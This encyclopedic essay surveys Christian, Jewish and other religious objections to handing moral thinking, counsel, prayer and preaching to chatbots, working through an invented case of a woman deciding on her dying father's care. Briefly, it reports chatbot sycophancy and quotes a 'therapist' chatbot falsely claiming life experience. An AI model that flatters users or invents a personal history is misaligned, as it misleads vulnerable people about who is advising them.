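# Religious and moral objections to handing human thinking, counsel and spiritual life to chatbots

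## What is handed over to chatbots, and two ways to object

A chatbot is a computer program that answers in ordinary conversation. The best-known chatbots are ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Most chatbots now run on a large language model, which is a statistical model of text. People use them to look things up, but also bring them family quarrels, grief, moral doubts and questions about God. Barone (2026) reported this shift in *As people turn to AI for spiritual guidance* for the National Catholic Reporter.

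Clergy, religious bodies and some philosophers object to handing human thinking, counsel and spiritual life to chatbots. Some of their worries are obvious. Chatbots make mistakes and flatter their users, and the companies behind them collect intimate information. But much of the objection is that a person who lets a chatbot do her moral thinking, or goes to it for comfort, has given something up even if the advice was excellent. Judging that claim requires knowing what a chatbot does and which human activity it has taken over.

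### How a chatbot produces an answer

Developers build a language model in two stages. In the first, software has the model estimate each next word (strictly, a fragment of a word) in a huge amount of text. After each estimate, the software slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actual next word more probable. In the second stage, people or other models grade sample answers, and the software adjusts the model to make the kinds of answer that got high grades more likely. When a user types a question, the model computes probabilities for the next word of a reply. The program picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Newer systems may also search the web or write out lengthy working before they reply, but they generate the working in the same way.

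Noreen Herzfeld, a theologian and computer scientist, warned in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Social Justice Webinar* of September 2023 that chatbots attribute things to the Bible that are not there because they choose each next word partly by chance. Josh Franklin, a rabbi on the same panel, had asked ChatGPT for Jewish texts on forgiveness and received the parable of the prodigal son, which comes from the Gospels. Models have become far more capable since then, and objections based on such errors grow weaker with each release.

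The output often reads as sympathetic, though nothing in the procedure requires sympathy. The training text includes letters, sermons, advice columns and many conversations in which people console one another, so a model can reproduce a consoling tone as easily as the tone of a manual. Graders also tend to like agreeable answers, which is one source of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear. Companies then choose a character for the product. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for two American consumer groups, opens with lines from a "therapist" chatbot, including "You can trust me" and "I've lived pieces of this too", though the chatbot had no life experience.

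People also turn to chatbots because they are always available. Pope Leo XIV (2026), in *Preserving Human Voices and Faces*, his message for the Catholic Church's World Day of Social Communications, describes chatbots as excessively "affectionate" and always present, and warns that they can come to shape people's emotional states unnoticed. Marcos Cruz, a 17-year-old who helps lead a parish youth group, is more appreciative in U.S. Catholic's *Should you heed AI's spiritual advice?* (2026). He writes that a chatbot is never irritable or busy, and that it is there when someone lies awake wondering whether God exists.

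### Four kinds of delegation

Delegation means letting a chatbot do the thinking, counselling or worship that a person would otherwise do alone or with others. Most objectors do not treat these very different acts alike.

Few of these critics mind when people use a chatbot to find facts. Franklin told the Council on Foreign Relations audience that he hopes people do go to ChatGPT or Google for information, such as how many times to shake the lulav, the bound branches that Jews wave at the festival of Sukkot. He said they come to synagogue for something else. *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) quotes the Hindu monk Swami Sarvapriyananda, who allows that AI may help with information and training but denies that it can transmit spirituality. One exception is the Catholic writer Leah Libresco Sargeant, who rejected the idea that a chatbot could be a catechist, a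 teacher of the basics of the faith, in a passage that the blogger ayjay (2024) reproduced. In her view, teaching doctrine is already a relationship, so even doctrine is not a neutral stock of facts to pass on.

Reflecting on a choice means setting out the considerations, noticing what one has missed and testing one's own reasons. Objectors are warier of delegating this, though they seldom forbid it. Herzfeld, Franklin and Leo XIV are all concerned with how much of the work the person still does. Herzfeld thought chatbots useful for early brainstorming for a homily or a youth group meeting, but urged care as the work neared a finished product. Franklin was more hopeful and thought people could concentrate on harder questions if a machine did the routine summarising. Leo XIV accepts that AI can assist with communication tasks but warns against "choosing to evade the effort of thinking for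 ourselves", which he expects to weaken cognitive, emotional and communication skills over time.

Counsel is advice given to a particular person about how to live, decide, grieve or believe. Resistance is firmer here. *Church Handbook Offers Enduring Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* announced The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' rules of December 2025. The church permits AI for research, editing and translation, but tells its leaders not to rely on it when they advise members on medical, financial, legal or other sensitive matters. It refers members who need help beyond spiritual guidance to competent professionals. Franklin gave two reasons for resisting. He said that AI breaks down on moral and emotional questions, which was a judgement about the systems of 2023. He also said that a program may recognise what someone feels but cannot feel it with them, an objection that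 would remain even if its answers improved.

Handing religious acts such as prayer, preaching and confession to chatbots meets the strongest resistance. Leo XIV (2026), in *Meeting with the Clergy of the Diocese of Rome*, asked priests to resist the temptation to prepare homilies with AI. He compared the brain to a muscle that dies without use. Most important, he said, a true homily shares the preacher's faith, which AI will never be able to do. Gerrit Gong, a Latter-day Saint apostle, said in The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints' *AI Can Further, Not Replace, Human Relationships* (2026) that AI "can answer questions, but it cannot answer prayers".

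The gradation is rough, because a single religious act may contain several kinds of work. Preparing a sermon, for example, involves research, brainstorming and writing. The research firm Barna found that 50 percent of American pastors use AI to brainstorm, 36 percent to research biblical or theological topics, and 24 percent to write sermons. Christianity Daily's *3 in 5 Churchgoers Concerned About AI's Impact on Christianity* summarises a Lifeway Research survey of 1,200 Protestant churchgoers, in which 44 percent approved of pastors using AI in sermon preparation and 43 percent opposed it.

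A similar pattern appears among the American public. A Pew Research Center survey (2025), written up by Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, found respondents open to AI for heavy data analysis and opposed to it in matters such as religion. While 74 percent would give AI at least a small role in weather forecasting and 46 percent in mental health support, 73 percent wanted it to have no role in advising people about their faith in God. The last figure may not reflect a theological objection, since respondents could have distrusted the technology or thought that nobody should give such advice.

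### Aid and substitution

Objectors consider both the kind of act being handed over and whether the chatbot serves as an aid, which prepares for or supports a human act or relationship, or as a substitute, which replaces it. Cruz, in U.S. Catholic, calls this the difference between a doorway and a room. He proposes judging church-built tools by how often they send users to a parish, not by how long they hold users' attention. A chatbot that responds to a child's question by directing the child to a living guide passes this test. RAND's *Are AI Companies Actually Ready to Play God?* (2025) mostly warns about flattery and delusion, but it also suggests that AI tools could serve as an aid by helping patients explain their spiritual needs to overworked doctors.

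A transcript often doesn't show which of the two has happened. Two people may type the same question and receive the same reply, but one rings a friend in the morning while the other feels that the matter is closed. The difference depends on what each person does next and what they would have done without the chatbot. At the Council on Foreign Relations event, Herzfeld said that people will use AI as a substitute if they lack the real thing, and that those who have close and caring relationships will find it less enticing. If she is right, substitution is partly a symptom of loneliness, and congregations that want less of it should attend to their own lonely members before they turn to the software.

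### Anna's case

In an invented case, Anna belongs to a congregation and meets with a small study group every Thursday. Her father is dying. Her brother wants the doctors to try one more course of treatment, but Anna wants to bring their father home for hospice care. They quarrelled and have not spoken for four days. At two in the morning, she opens a chatbot. She could instead have written to a friend, called her pastor in the morning or waited for Thursday's study group.

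Her choice is not strange. Crossmap News' *Young Christians find AI easier to talk to than humans* (2026) describes Christians in their twenties and thirties who take spiritual struggles and life decisions to AI before they take them to a pastor or elder. One in ten US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for emotional support. In Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *A Catholic AI app Promises Answers for the Faithful. Can it succeed?*, technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green says that some people feel very uncomfortable raising existential questions with another person, and that some have had bad experiences when they tried.

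Anna's half-hour conversation includes all four kinds of delegation. She asks what the proposed treatment usually achieves at this stage of the disease. She asks for the best reasons for her brother's position and for her own. Then she asks whether she is being selfish and whether she should apologise first. Finally, she asks for a prayer to read at her father's bedside.

A harm-based critique is an objection that depends on chatbots making someone worse off, for example through bad advice, dependence or loss of privacy. Such a critic would first question the chatbot's accuracy. The University of Texas at Austin's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Medical Advice* grants that chatbots can help with general health education but warns students not to let them replace professional care, and Anna's first question is about a particular man whose records the chatbot has not seen. The critic would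 next question its safety, because it has only Anna's account of the quarrel and, if it is sycophantic, may tell her that her brother is the unreasonable one. Psychiatric Times (2026) warns that companion chatbots, which companies design to agree and affirm, can create echo chambers, and that vulnerable users can become dependent on them. The critic's last concern would be privacy, because Anna has typed her father's diagnosis and her family's grievances into a company's system. The Next Web (2026) reports that 71 percent of Americans in Pew's surveys expect AI to make personal data less secure.

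If the medical information was right, the chatbot took the brother's side seriously and told Anna to apologise, and no one else will ever read the exchange, the harm-based critic has no objection left to what happened that night. Most of the religious critic's objections remain, because they concern who Anna did not speak to and what she did not do herself.

Anna has rehearsed her brother's case with a machine but has yet to hear it from him. Leo XIV argues that people who replace relationships with AI systems surround themselves with mirrors and lose the chance to meet others, who are always different from them. Her friend, pastor and study group also lost the chance to help. Anna also did not work out for herself whether she was being selfish, or search for words to pray. RaShan Frost, research director of the Southern Baptist Convention's Ethics and Religious Liberty Commission, makes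 a similar complaint about sermons in remarks that Beliefnet carried. He says that scripture works on the preacher during preparation and that AI bypasses this. His objection would stand even if AI produced a better sermon.

The same objector often gives both kinds of reason. Leo XIV also complains of bias and inaccuracy. The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints teaches that AI cannot replace divine inspiration, and it also has an ordinary rule against entering confidential information into outside tools.

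The religious critic's questions make sense only if some activities matter apart from their results. Philosophers call something a constitutive good if it is part of a good life in itself and not only a means to some other benefit. If a father read to his daughter at bedtime only to get her to sleep and teach her new words, a recording by a trained actor might do it better. Most parents would still feel that they had given something up by playing the recording every night, because reading to a child is part of being her parent. A constitutive good remains a good even when it gives way to other needs, so these parents need not think the recording wicked, and a father on a night shift may be glad of it.

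A sceptic will reply that the father is really worried about a delayed effect, such as his daughter growing up less close to him, and that this is an ordinary harm that takes longer to appear. The religious critic must hold that something would be missing even without any such effect.

### Thinking, persons and community

Critics give three kinds of reasons for believing that Anna lost something, and each combines a value judgement with testable claims.

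One objection to handing over thinking is that people ought to do their own moral reasoning. On this view, a correct verdict that Anna merely accepted is worth less than one she understands. No experiment can show whether understanding has that worth. The Pope's comparison with muscles raises a different objection, that people who stop exercising their judgement will judge worse. Psychologists can look for that decline.

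Another argument is that counsel must come from someone who can care about Anna and answer for what they tell her. Whether advice without such a person behind it still counts as counsel is a question of value, though researchers can measure whether people feel understood by a chatbot, or act differently on its advice than on a friend's. The argument also assumes that chatbots are not conscious and feel nothing, which Herzfeld and Franklin both took for granted. That is a claim of fact, but there is no agreed test for it.

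The last concerns community. On this view, a congregation exists partly to work through its members' troubles together, and private answers leave it with less of that work. Whether a shared struggle is better than a quick solution is again a matter of value. The factual half is displacement, the claim that people give chatbots time and trust they would otherwise give to other people. To test it, researchers would have to find out whether someone like Anna, without the chatbot at two in the morning, would have written to her friend, waited for Thursday, or told no one.

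## What the Christian churches have said

Several churches have published documents on AI that bear on Anna's case. In them, church leaders explain why she might lose something even if the chatbot advised her well. They do not all agree on how much she or her pastor may hand over to a chatbot.

In January 2025 the Vatican departments for doctrine and for culture and education jointly issued *Antiqua et Nova*, a note comparing artificial and human intelligence. The note is mainly for the parents, teachers, pastors and bishops who pass on the faith, and it defines intelligence before it discusses how to use AI.

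### Human intelligence in the Vatican's note

In the Vatican's view, human intelligence belongs to the whole person, including the body, the feelings and ties to other people, while an AI system performs tasks without thinking. Engineers usually call a program intelligent when it does tasks that take intelligence in people, a definition the Vatican thinks leaves out most of what intelligence is. In Alan Turing's test, for example, a machine passes if a person cannot tell its behaviour from a human being's, however the machine produced it.

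The argument about the body comes from the Catholic doctrine that body and soul form a single nature, so people normally come to know things through their bodies. The note's examples of experiences that teach people include an illness, an embrace of reconciliation and a sunset. A language model has processed many descriptions of illness but has never been ill. If Anna's brother has sat by their father's bed, he knows something about this death that she could not have typed into a chatbot.

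The argument about relationships starts from the Trinity, the Christian belief that God is three persons who give themselves to one another in love. The Vatican infers that human beings, made in God's image, exist for the same kind of giving. It says that people learn with and through others, and that a friend who knows the right word to say is showing intelligence. If this is right, talking with a friend would have been a way for Anna to reach a decision, but also part of thinking well and part of the love of neighbour that Catholics hold inseparable from the love of God. This gives believers a theological reason to call counsel a constitutive good.

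The Vatican also holds that only a human being is a moral agent, someone who chooses freely, listens to conscience and accepts the consequences. People who follow an AI system's results therefore remain responsible for the power they have delegated to it. If the chatbot advises Anna to bring her father home and she does so, the decision is still hers. The note warns users against relying too heavily on AI for their decisions, but does not tell them never to use it for them.

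The Vatican writes that AI "cannot currently replicate moral discernment", which leaves open the possibility that better systems could. It denies outright that any AI application can genuinely experience empathy, because it thinks the body plays a central role in emotion. A reader who believes that a mind without a body could have feelings will not accept this reasoning.

According to the Church's note, a person's worth comes from being created in God's image, and an unborn child or an unconscious patient has it in full. Because this worth does not depend on outperforming machines, better chatbots cannot lower it. It also does not come from the things AI cannot do, so the objection to chatbots has to rest on what people owe to God and to one another.

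The Vatican gives moderate practical advice. It regards technical skill as a gift from God and welcomes AI that helps people form real connections. It says nobody should present an AI system as a person, and that doing so to defraud someone is a grave wrong. It worries most about children, who may learn from chatbots to treat human relationships as transactions and their teachers as dispensers of information.

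### The charge of idolatry

In the Bible, an idol is something people make and then treat as a god. The Vatican applies this idea to companionship, warning that people who substitute interactions with technology for their relationships with God and others may end up with "a lifeless image". The biblical passages it cites describe Israelites who exchanged God for the statue of an ox, and pagans who exchanged him for images of creatures.

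Aleteia (2025), a Catholic news site, reported a blunter passage in which the Vatican calls it idolatry to claim to replace God with a work of one's own hands. That passage responds to scientists who believe AI could match or surpass human intelligence, so it has little to do with someone like Anna. CAPP-USA's *Antiqua et Nova*, a commentary from a Catholic lay organisation, describes the more ordinary temptation to look to AI as a source of meaning.

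The Seventh-day Adventist Church, a Protestant denomination that began in nineteenth-century America, has also applied biblical warnings about idols to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Use in the Church*, the ethics committee of its Biblical Research Institute cites Psalm 115, which mocks idols that have mouths but cannot speak, and Isaiah 44, in which a man burns half a log to cook his dinner and prays to the other half. The committee concludes that Christians should not let AI have emotional, psychological or spiritual power over them.

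Very few users literally worship their chatbots, and Anna does not. But preachers have long used "idolatry" more widely, to include trusting any created thing to give what only God can give. In that sense, Anna does nothing wrong when she asks her chatbot about her father's treatment, but she would come closer to idolatry if she asked it whether God had forgiven her and was content with the reply.

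The wider sense of idolatry also covers money, careers and admired preachers, so it gives no special reason to worry about chatbots. Chatbots are special because they answer, unlike the statues the psalmist ridiculed for their silence. Better answers would also make the temptation stronger, so improving chatbots would not remove this objection, though it might reduce complaints about accuracy. But the objection will persuade only people who already believe there is a God to replace, whereas unbelievers can accept much of the Vatican's argument about relationships.

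### Leo XIV on ready-made answers and simulated care

Leo XIV made AI the main subject of his first encyclical, a formal letter in which a pope teaches the whole Church (*Magnifica Humanitas*, 2026). He signed it on 15 May, and the Vatican released it on 25 May (*Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV*, 2026). The signing came 135 years after Leo XIII issued *Rerum Novarum*, the Church's response to the Industrial Revolution.

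Leo XIV opens with two building projects from the Bible. At Babel, people who share one language and one technology build a tower to make a name for themselves, and end up unable to understand one another. In Jerusalem after the exile, Nehemiah gives each family a section of the ruined wall to rebuild instead of imposing a solution from above, and the people recover both their city and their ties to one another. Leo XIV wants readers to ask which project their use of AI resembles.

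In paragraph 99 Leo XIV says that AI systems have no body and no experiences, feel neither joy nor pain, and do not know from within what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean. He says they have no conscience, since they neither judge good and evil nor bear responsibility for consequences. They can simulate empathy, but do not understand what they produce. He allows that they learn in a way, but he calls this statistical adaptation to data and feedback, whereas people grow through choices, mistakes, forgiveness and fidelity. He makes these claims confidently, although he concedes in paragraph 98 that even the developers have only a limited understanding of how the systems work.

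In paragraph 100, Leo XIV writes that quick and easy results make life easier for users, but can also encourage them to look for ready-made answers and can weaken their creativity and judgement. The answers seem objective, so users may overlook the cultural assumptions of those who designed and trained the system.

Leo XIV accepts that artificial words of advice, empathy or friendship can be "at times genuinely helpful", though he says they build only the appearance of a relationship. Many critics of companion chatbots fear that users will forget they are talking to a machine. He is more afraid that people will gradually lose the desire for human connection, which could happen even to those who never forget it.

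Anna knows that there is nobody at the other end. A friend she woke at two in the morning might be tired, say the wrong thing, or need her help the following week. If Anna gets used to comfort without these difficulties, she may stop ringing her friends. Leo XIV offers no evidence for that prediction in this paragraph. He also considers simulated care particularly risky for people who have no one else, whereas a common defence of chatbots is that they do those people the most good.

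Leo XIV returns to the subject of thinking in paragraph 140, on education. He fears that quick answers and summaries will extinguish the desire to ask questions. He borrows an image from Plato, who wrote that people understand the deepest things only after long discussion, in which they strike ideas and experiences together like flints until a spark catches. On this account, the effort is part of coming to understand, and a summary leaves it out. Teaching people about AI therefore includes teaching them when not to use it.

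In the official English text, the Pope then asks readers to learn "restraint in the use of AI". Brussels Signal's *Pope Leo XIV urges 'fast from AI' in first encyclical* gives the sentence as "We must educate ourselves in fasting from AI". The difference seems to come from translation, but "fasting" means more to a Christian reader. Christians consider food good, but fast from it for a limited time to master an appetite and turn their attention to God. A fast from AI would be the same kind of discipline and would not imply that AI is evil. Neither wording comes with a rule about how long or how often.

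In paragraphs 146 and 147, Leo XIV suggests what people might do with the time. He worries about an education in which a constant flow of information replaces research, reflection and discernment, which means patiently working out what one ought to do. He says many educators complain that people "know many things" but still cannot find direction in their lives. He recommends silence, in-depth study, reading and careful analysis, and thinks people may lose their inner freedom without them. He says schools need not keep pace with the digital world but should offer shared time for learning and relationships that people can trust. He also appeals to families and Christian communities, which includes Anna's Thursday study group.

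Some of the encyclical's reasons are about consequences. In a passage on care, Leo XIV says that acts such as reading stories to a child or keeping an old person company train people to recognise others as persons. But he also calls the ability to care a fundamental dimension of being human, which makes it part of a good human life, apart from its effects. He accepts technology that helps carers plan and organise.

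Leo XIV also argues that making AI more moral is not enough to answer the objection if a few people decide what its morality will be. He invokes subsidiarity, the principle that decisions belong at the level closest to the people they affect, and asks that communities keep the power to question and correct such systems. The Biblical Research Institute committee similarly warns that the values that companies such as OpenAI promote may conflict with Adventist beliefs. It quotes OpenAI's statement that the company designed ChatGPT's default personality to respect different values. A church could avoid this problem by building its own chatbot, as some Catholic developers have done, but the objections about care and effort would still apply.

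### Southern Baptist and Adventist advice to ministers

The Southern Baptist Convention is the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. In April 2026 pastors, professors and representatives of every Southern Baptist national body met in Brentwood, Tennessee, to draft guidance for ministers. Lifeway Christian Resources' *Brentwood Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Christian Ministry* (2026) appeared in June. It is much more practical than the Catholic documents because its drafters were writing for pastors with weekly sermons to prepare.

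The drafters are firmest about personal ministry, saying that AI should never replace counselling, mentoring or personal discipleship (guiding another believer's growth in faith), because the systems are impersonal, however well they imitate human connection. They also believe that nobody gains godly wisdom quickly or in isolation. Ministering to real people, they write, is "time consuming, messy, and difficult yet beautifully rewarding", and they reject efficiency as a reason to avoid it.

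For other work, Lifeway Christian Resources says ministers may use AI with wisdom in brainstorming, research, writing and editing, and as a help in missions, though never as a substitute for a missionary. It says that whatever carries a minister's name must be the minister's own work, and that ministers should discuss any use of AI openly with fellow leaders, staff, volunteers and the wider church. It suggests that if a pastor cannot be open about a particular use, that use may be one that would make people doubt his integrity.

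A pastor who admits that a chatbot wrote his sermon has not deceived anyone, but he has still skipped the study. The drafters treat this as a separate problem, calling over-reliance and outsourcing an abdication of the responsibility God has given him. They do not say how much help is too much, so a pastor who asks for an outline and then rewrites every line has to decide for himself whether the tool added to his work or replaced it.

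The Adventist committee, from the Biblical Research Institute, starts from a different duty, which is to think for oneself. It quotes Ellen G. White, a founder of the church whose writings Adventists regard as prophetic, and applies her words to AI: "No man should be relied upon to think for us." It adds that God asks for worship with the mind and will judge each person for his or her own words and actions. The committee also warns that continued reliance on AI can harm the brain's performance, citing a news report on a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That is thin support for so broad a claim, but the religious duty does not depend on the claim about the brain.

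White's rule applies to human advisers as much as to machines, so Anna should not let her pastor decide for her either. The Vatican, by contrast, starts from the belief that people think well with and through others. An Adventist who prayed and studied the Bible by herself until she reached her own conclusion would satisfy White, but the Vatican might think she had missed something by doing so without other people. The two churches differ less in practice, since the committee also says that AI should not replace personal presence in pastoral care, counselling, mentorship or worship.

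The Biblical Research Institute committee goes further than the other churches on emotional support, telling Christians not to use AI for it at all and not to form emotional bonds with AI. It advises against relying on AI to prepare sermons, class material or prayers, and against using chatbots as the main resource for Bible study or spiritual questions. Its list of good uses includes translation, bookkeeping, tools for studying scripture and help for people with disabilities. It also accepts using AI to analyse data on members' attendance and engagement. The Southern Baptist drafters are more wary of this, cautioning that AI can reveal things about congregations that it would be unwise for their pastors to know.

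### Prayer, preaching and the sacraments

All these churches think that some religious acts cannot pass to a machine, but the reason changes with the act.

Prayer is a person speaking to God. A program can generate the words of a prayer, but if Leo XIV's description of AI is right, then nobody is speaking when it does, and a chatbot that produced prayers all night on Anna's behalf would not be praying for her father.

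Anna, though, asked for words she could read at his bedside. Christians have always prayed in words that other people wrote, from the Psalms to the prayer books of many churches, so the fault cannot be that the words are borrowed. A critic can reply that the psalmist prayed his psalm first, and that someone who recites it joins everyone else who has prayed it. That difference is real and may make the psalm a better choice, but Anna can still pray the chatbot's words if she means them. The Adventist advice against relying on AI for prayers makes better sense as a warning about habit, because someone who never looks for her own words may slowly lose the ability to say what she wants from God. When the Latter-day Saint apostle Gerrit Gong said that AI cannot answer prayers, he was making a separate point about who receives them.

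Preaching is harder to classify, because a sermon also conveys information, which a machine can supply. The churches therefore look at what happens to the preacher. Leo XIV argued that a homily shares the preacher's own faith, and RaShan Frost argued that scripture works on the preacher during preparation. Lifeway Christian Resources holds that the Holy Spirit uses scripture to transform both teacher and learner, which supports Frost's argument.

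The Biblical Research Institute committee writes that the Holy Spirit speaks to human minds and hearts, "not through AI", but a few sentences later it makes the unusual concession that the Spirit can still use AI-generated sermons to reach people who need to hear them. The two remarks are consistent if the Spirit acts in the listener and not in the machine. But then a congregation might get all it needs from a chatbot's sermon, and only the preacher would lose anything. The committee resists this conclusion by arguing that a preacher whom the Bible has not changed will have limited effect on his hearers, however accurate his sermon. That may be true, but listeners would have to notice whether the Bible had changed him.

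In the sixteenth century the Church of England issued books of homilies for its clergy to read aloud, partly because many of them could not preach well. This complicates the objection that an AI-written sermon does not come from the preacher's own study, since those homilies did not either. Defenders of the homilies can say that a believer wrote them, and that the clergyman could make them his own by believing what he read. A pastor who believes every word of an AI-written sermon can also say he has made it his own, but he cannot say that a believer wrote it. Anyone who thinks this difference settles the matter has to hold that the congregation needs the sermon's writer to have faith, and not only the preacher who delivers it.

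The sacraments raise different questions because they are not mainly messages. Catholics believe that in the Eucharist Christ gives himself in bread and wine and gathers the Church together. Leo XIV calls the Eucharist a deeply personal encounter that is "never simply an act of individual piety", and quotes St Augustine, who told new Christians that the bread on the altar was the sacrament of their own unity. A chatbot can explain all this to Anna at any hour, but it cannot give her the bread or receive it beside her. Leo XIV also asks Christians to cherish occasions when physical presence is crucial, including shared meals and time with the lonely.

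The argument about the preacher's faith does not apply to the sacraments. Since Augustine's time the Catholic Church has taught that a sacrament does not depend on the holiness of the priest, so a priest who has lost his faith may preach emptily and still celebrate a valid Mass. He must be a priest and intend to do what the Church does. But in an emergency anyone with that intention may baptize, even a non-Christian. If AI systems do not understand what they produce, as Leo XIV maintains, they would seem unable to have that intention either.

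Southern Baptists could not use this argument in the same form. They generally treat baptism and the Lord's Supper as acts of obedience and remembrance, and they have no priesthood in the Catholic sense. The Brentwood document does not discuss either rite. Its view that ministry is embodied and takes place in community would still exclude a machine from administering them, but for the same reasons that exclude it from counselling.

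### What members have to obey

None of these documents makes it an offence for Anna to open a chatbot. An encyclical has the most authority of them, and Church law asks Catholics to give its teaching a "religious submission" of mind and will even when the pope does not declare it infallible. That applies most clearly to doctrine, such as the dignity of the person, and less to judgements about what current software can do. Leo XIV himself says that any statement about AI risks going out of date quickly. The Vatican's note ranks lower because it comes from two departments. *Morality of AI depends on human choices, Vatican says in new document*, published by the United States bishops' conference, reports that the cardinals who head the departments signed it and Pope Francis approved it on 14 January 2025. Leo XIV's words to the priests of Rome about homilies were an appeal without the force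 of law.

Southern Baptist congregations govern themselves, so no one can enforce the "never" in the Lifeway Christian Resources statement on a local church. The drafters offer the statement to help churches begin conversations, and accept that Christian views on AI will vary. It is more likely to have influence through training, since it thanks the presidents of all six Southern Baptist seminaries for their support. The Adventist committee stops short of a ban, writing "we do not recommend". It is sterner about undisclosed use, which it regards as plagiarism and says can lead to disciplinary or even legal action.

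The Latter-day Saint rules are more like instructions, because they are in the handbook that local leaders follow. They cover leaders who advise members on sensitive matters, but do not stop a member from asking a chatbot the same question at home. The Southern Baptist statement has the same gap, because it was written for ministers. Yet much of the churches' objection concerns what ordinary believers do in private, which churches can influence only through teaching and example.

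### Christians who want to use it

Barna's figures showed that many pastors have not waited for guidance. The documents give them some support. Leo XIV says that technological innovation can be a way to take part in God's creation, and calls the digital world a new continent for missionaries. Lifeway Christian Resources gives thanks for believers who work in AI, and says that God can and does use AI to carry the gospel. Supporters can fairly argue that translation brings teaching to people who could not otherwise follow it, and that a pastor who does two hours less research can spend that time with someone who is dying, perhaps Anna's father.

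The Southern Baptist drafters grant that AI may save time, but insist that its use promote contact between people. A pastor who saves two hours by using AI may not spend them with people, and if he fills them with administration, the case for saving them is much weaker. A church that wanted to know whether AI was helping its ministry could begin by counting pastoral visits.

The churches differ most over people who have no one to visit them. Suppose Anna had no congregation and her brother was her only close relative. The Adventist committee would still advise her not to seek emotional support from the chatbot. Leo XIV allows that its words might help her, but fears their effect on her over time. A young Catholic like Marcos Cruz, who judges a religious chatbot by how often it sends people to a parish, would want it to comfort her that night and help her find a church by Sunday.

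## What Jewish, Muslim, Hindu and Buddhist teachers have said

No one can issue an encyclical for all Jews, all Muslims, all Hindus or all Buddhists. Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria, an online library of Jewish texts, raised this difficulty in *As AI reshapes society, Jewish leaders grapple with what comes next* (Jewish Insider, 2026), saying that in the Jewish world "it's not clear whose job it is" to think about AI. Individual rabbis, muftis and monks have answered questions about chatbots, but each speaks only for the people who accept his authority. The Vatican began by defining intelligence, while these teachers more often begin by considering the person who asks a question and the person who answers it.

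### The rabbi who rules

Observant Jews live by halakhah, a body of law that covers food, the Sabbath, business and medical care. When they do not know what the law requires, they ask a rabbi, who gives a ruling (psak) for their case. If Anna and her brother were Orthodox Jews, they would ask their father's doctors what another course of treatment usually achieves, and ask a rabbi whether they may refuse it.

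*AI for Halacha* (Mann, 2026) separates such rulings from information. Mann, a rabbi who answers the public's questions for a Jerusalem institute, expects that people will one day trust AI to tell them the settled law, just as they have always asked better-read acquaintances. A new question, or one in which considerations conflict, needs a ruling, and under Deuteronomy such matters go to human judges. Mann adds that the scholars' decision outweighs even a sign from heaven, alluding to a Talmudic story in which a heavenly voice sides with one rabbi in a legal argument and his colleagues outvote him anyway. By that reasoning, even a machine that knew more than every living rabbi could not overrule them.

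Mann also thinks that today's systems are unreliable. He asked three AI models which blessings to say over seven foods. All three were right about the foods with one accepted answer, but they gave different answers where the authorities disagree. He says a scholar who checks everything may use AI to find opinions, but calls it usually "highly irresponsible" for anyone else to get Torah information that way. Better models could make that advice outdated, but they would not affect his argument from Deuteronomy.

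Other rabbis stress that the right answer depends on who is asking. Aaron Glatt, a New York rabbi and physician, told Jewish Action, in *AI Meets Halachah*, that the twentieth-century authority Joseph B. Soloveitchik sometimes gave two people different answers to the same question on the same day because their circumstances differed. Glatt also told of a man who asked a rabbi known as the Beit Halevi whether he could use milk for the four cups that Jews drink at the Passover meal. Jewish law keeps milk and meat apart, so the rabbi realised that the man would not be having meat and was probably too poor to buy any. He said yes, and had his wife send the family money. A good chatbot might also notice the man's poverty, but someone would still have to give him the money.

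Raskin points out in *AI Paskening Halacha* that rabbis were already reluctant to answer certain questions from strangers by phone or text. The objection therefore applies to distant humans as well as to machines, which makes it more consistent but also less decisive. Mann's own service answers people its rabbis may never meet, and a user who has talked to a chatbot for months may have told it more about herself than she ever told her rabbi.

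Raskin, who serves a community of Chabad Hasidim in Israel, also has objections that more information would not remove. He holds that only a soul in a body can pass on God's ruling, and that God helps an upright, God-fearing rabbi to rule correctly. The Chabad article *Can AI Replace Rabbis* illustrates this with a story about Yechezkel Landau, the rabbi of Prague in the eighteenth century. Rivals tested him with complicated cases, and he got one wrong. He replied that they must have made that case up, because God promises help only when someone really needs to know what to do. The article also says that a rabbi must have apprenticed with an experienced one, and quotes a Talmudic sage who called a learned man without such training an ignoramus. A contributor to Jewish Vues argues in *Is an AI Posek Kosher?* that only people bound by the commandments can create a legal reality by ruling, so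 an AI never could, though a qualified Jewish child could in principle.

The Israeli rabbi Michael Abraham rejects nearly all of this. In *On Technological Phobias and AI Rulings*, he argues that today's rabbis, unlike the ancient high court, have no formal authority. People rely on them for their expertise, which ordination exams could also test in a machine. He quotes Rabbi Yaakov Ariel, who approvingly cites the view that a Torah scroll checked by a person who made a mistake is preferable to one checked by a computer that made none. Abraham calls this absurd. As for knowing the questioner, he thinks an expert should explain the permitted options and the drawbacks of each, then let her choose. If she also wants a relationship with a rabbi, she can go to one, but that gives others no reason to avoid the machine.

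Abraham's argument is strong against anyone who objects only that machines make mistakes, but it does not answer Mann's belief that God assigned the decision to human beings, whether or not they are the best at it. It also implies that a chatbot that laid out what the law permits and then stopped would leave Anna more of the moral work than a rabbi who ruled for her.

In J. Weekly, the technology writer Danielle Sobkin describes a friend who asked an AI tool whether she could walk down a hallway with motion-sensor lights on the Sabbath, when observant Jews do not switch lights on. The tool gave her a ruling with sources. When Sobkin tried the same question, the options she received ended with advice to consult a local Orthodox rabbi. Her friend never consulted one, saying, "The AI answer was good enough." Finegold (2025), in *Should You Pose Your Questions About Judaism to AI?*, cites a Talmudic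 rule against taking a question that one sage has answered to another in the hope of a more lenient reply. A chatbot makes this much easier, since a user can reword her question until she likes the answer.

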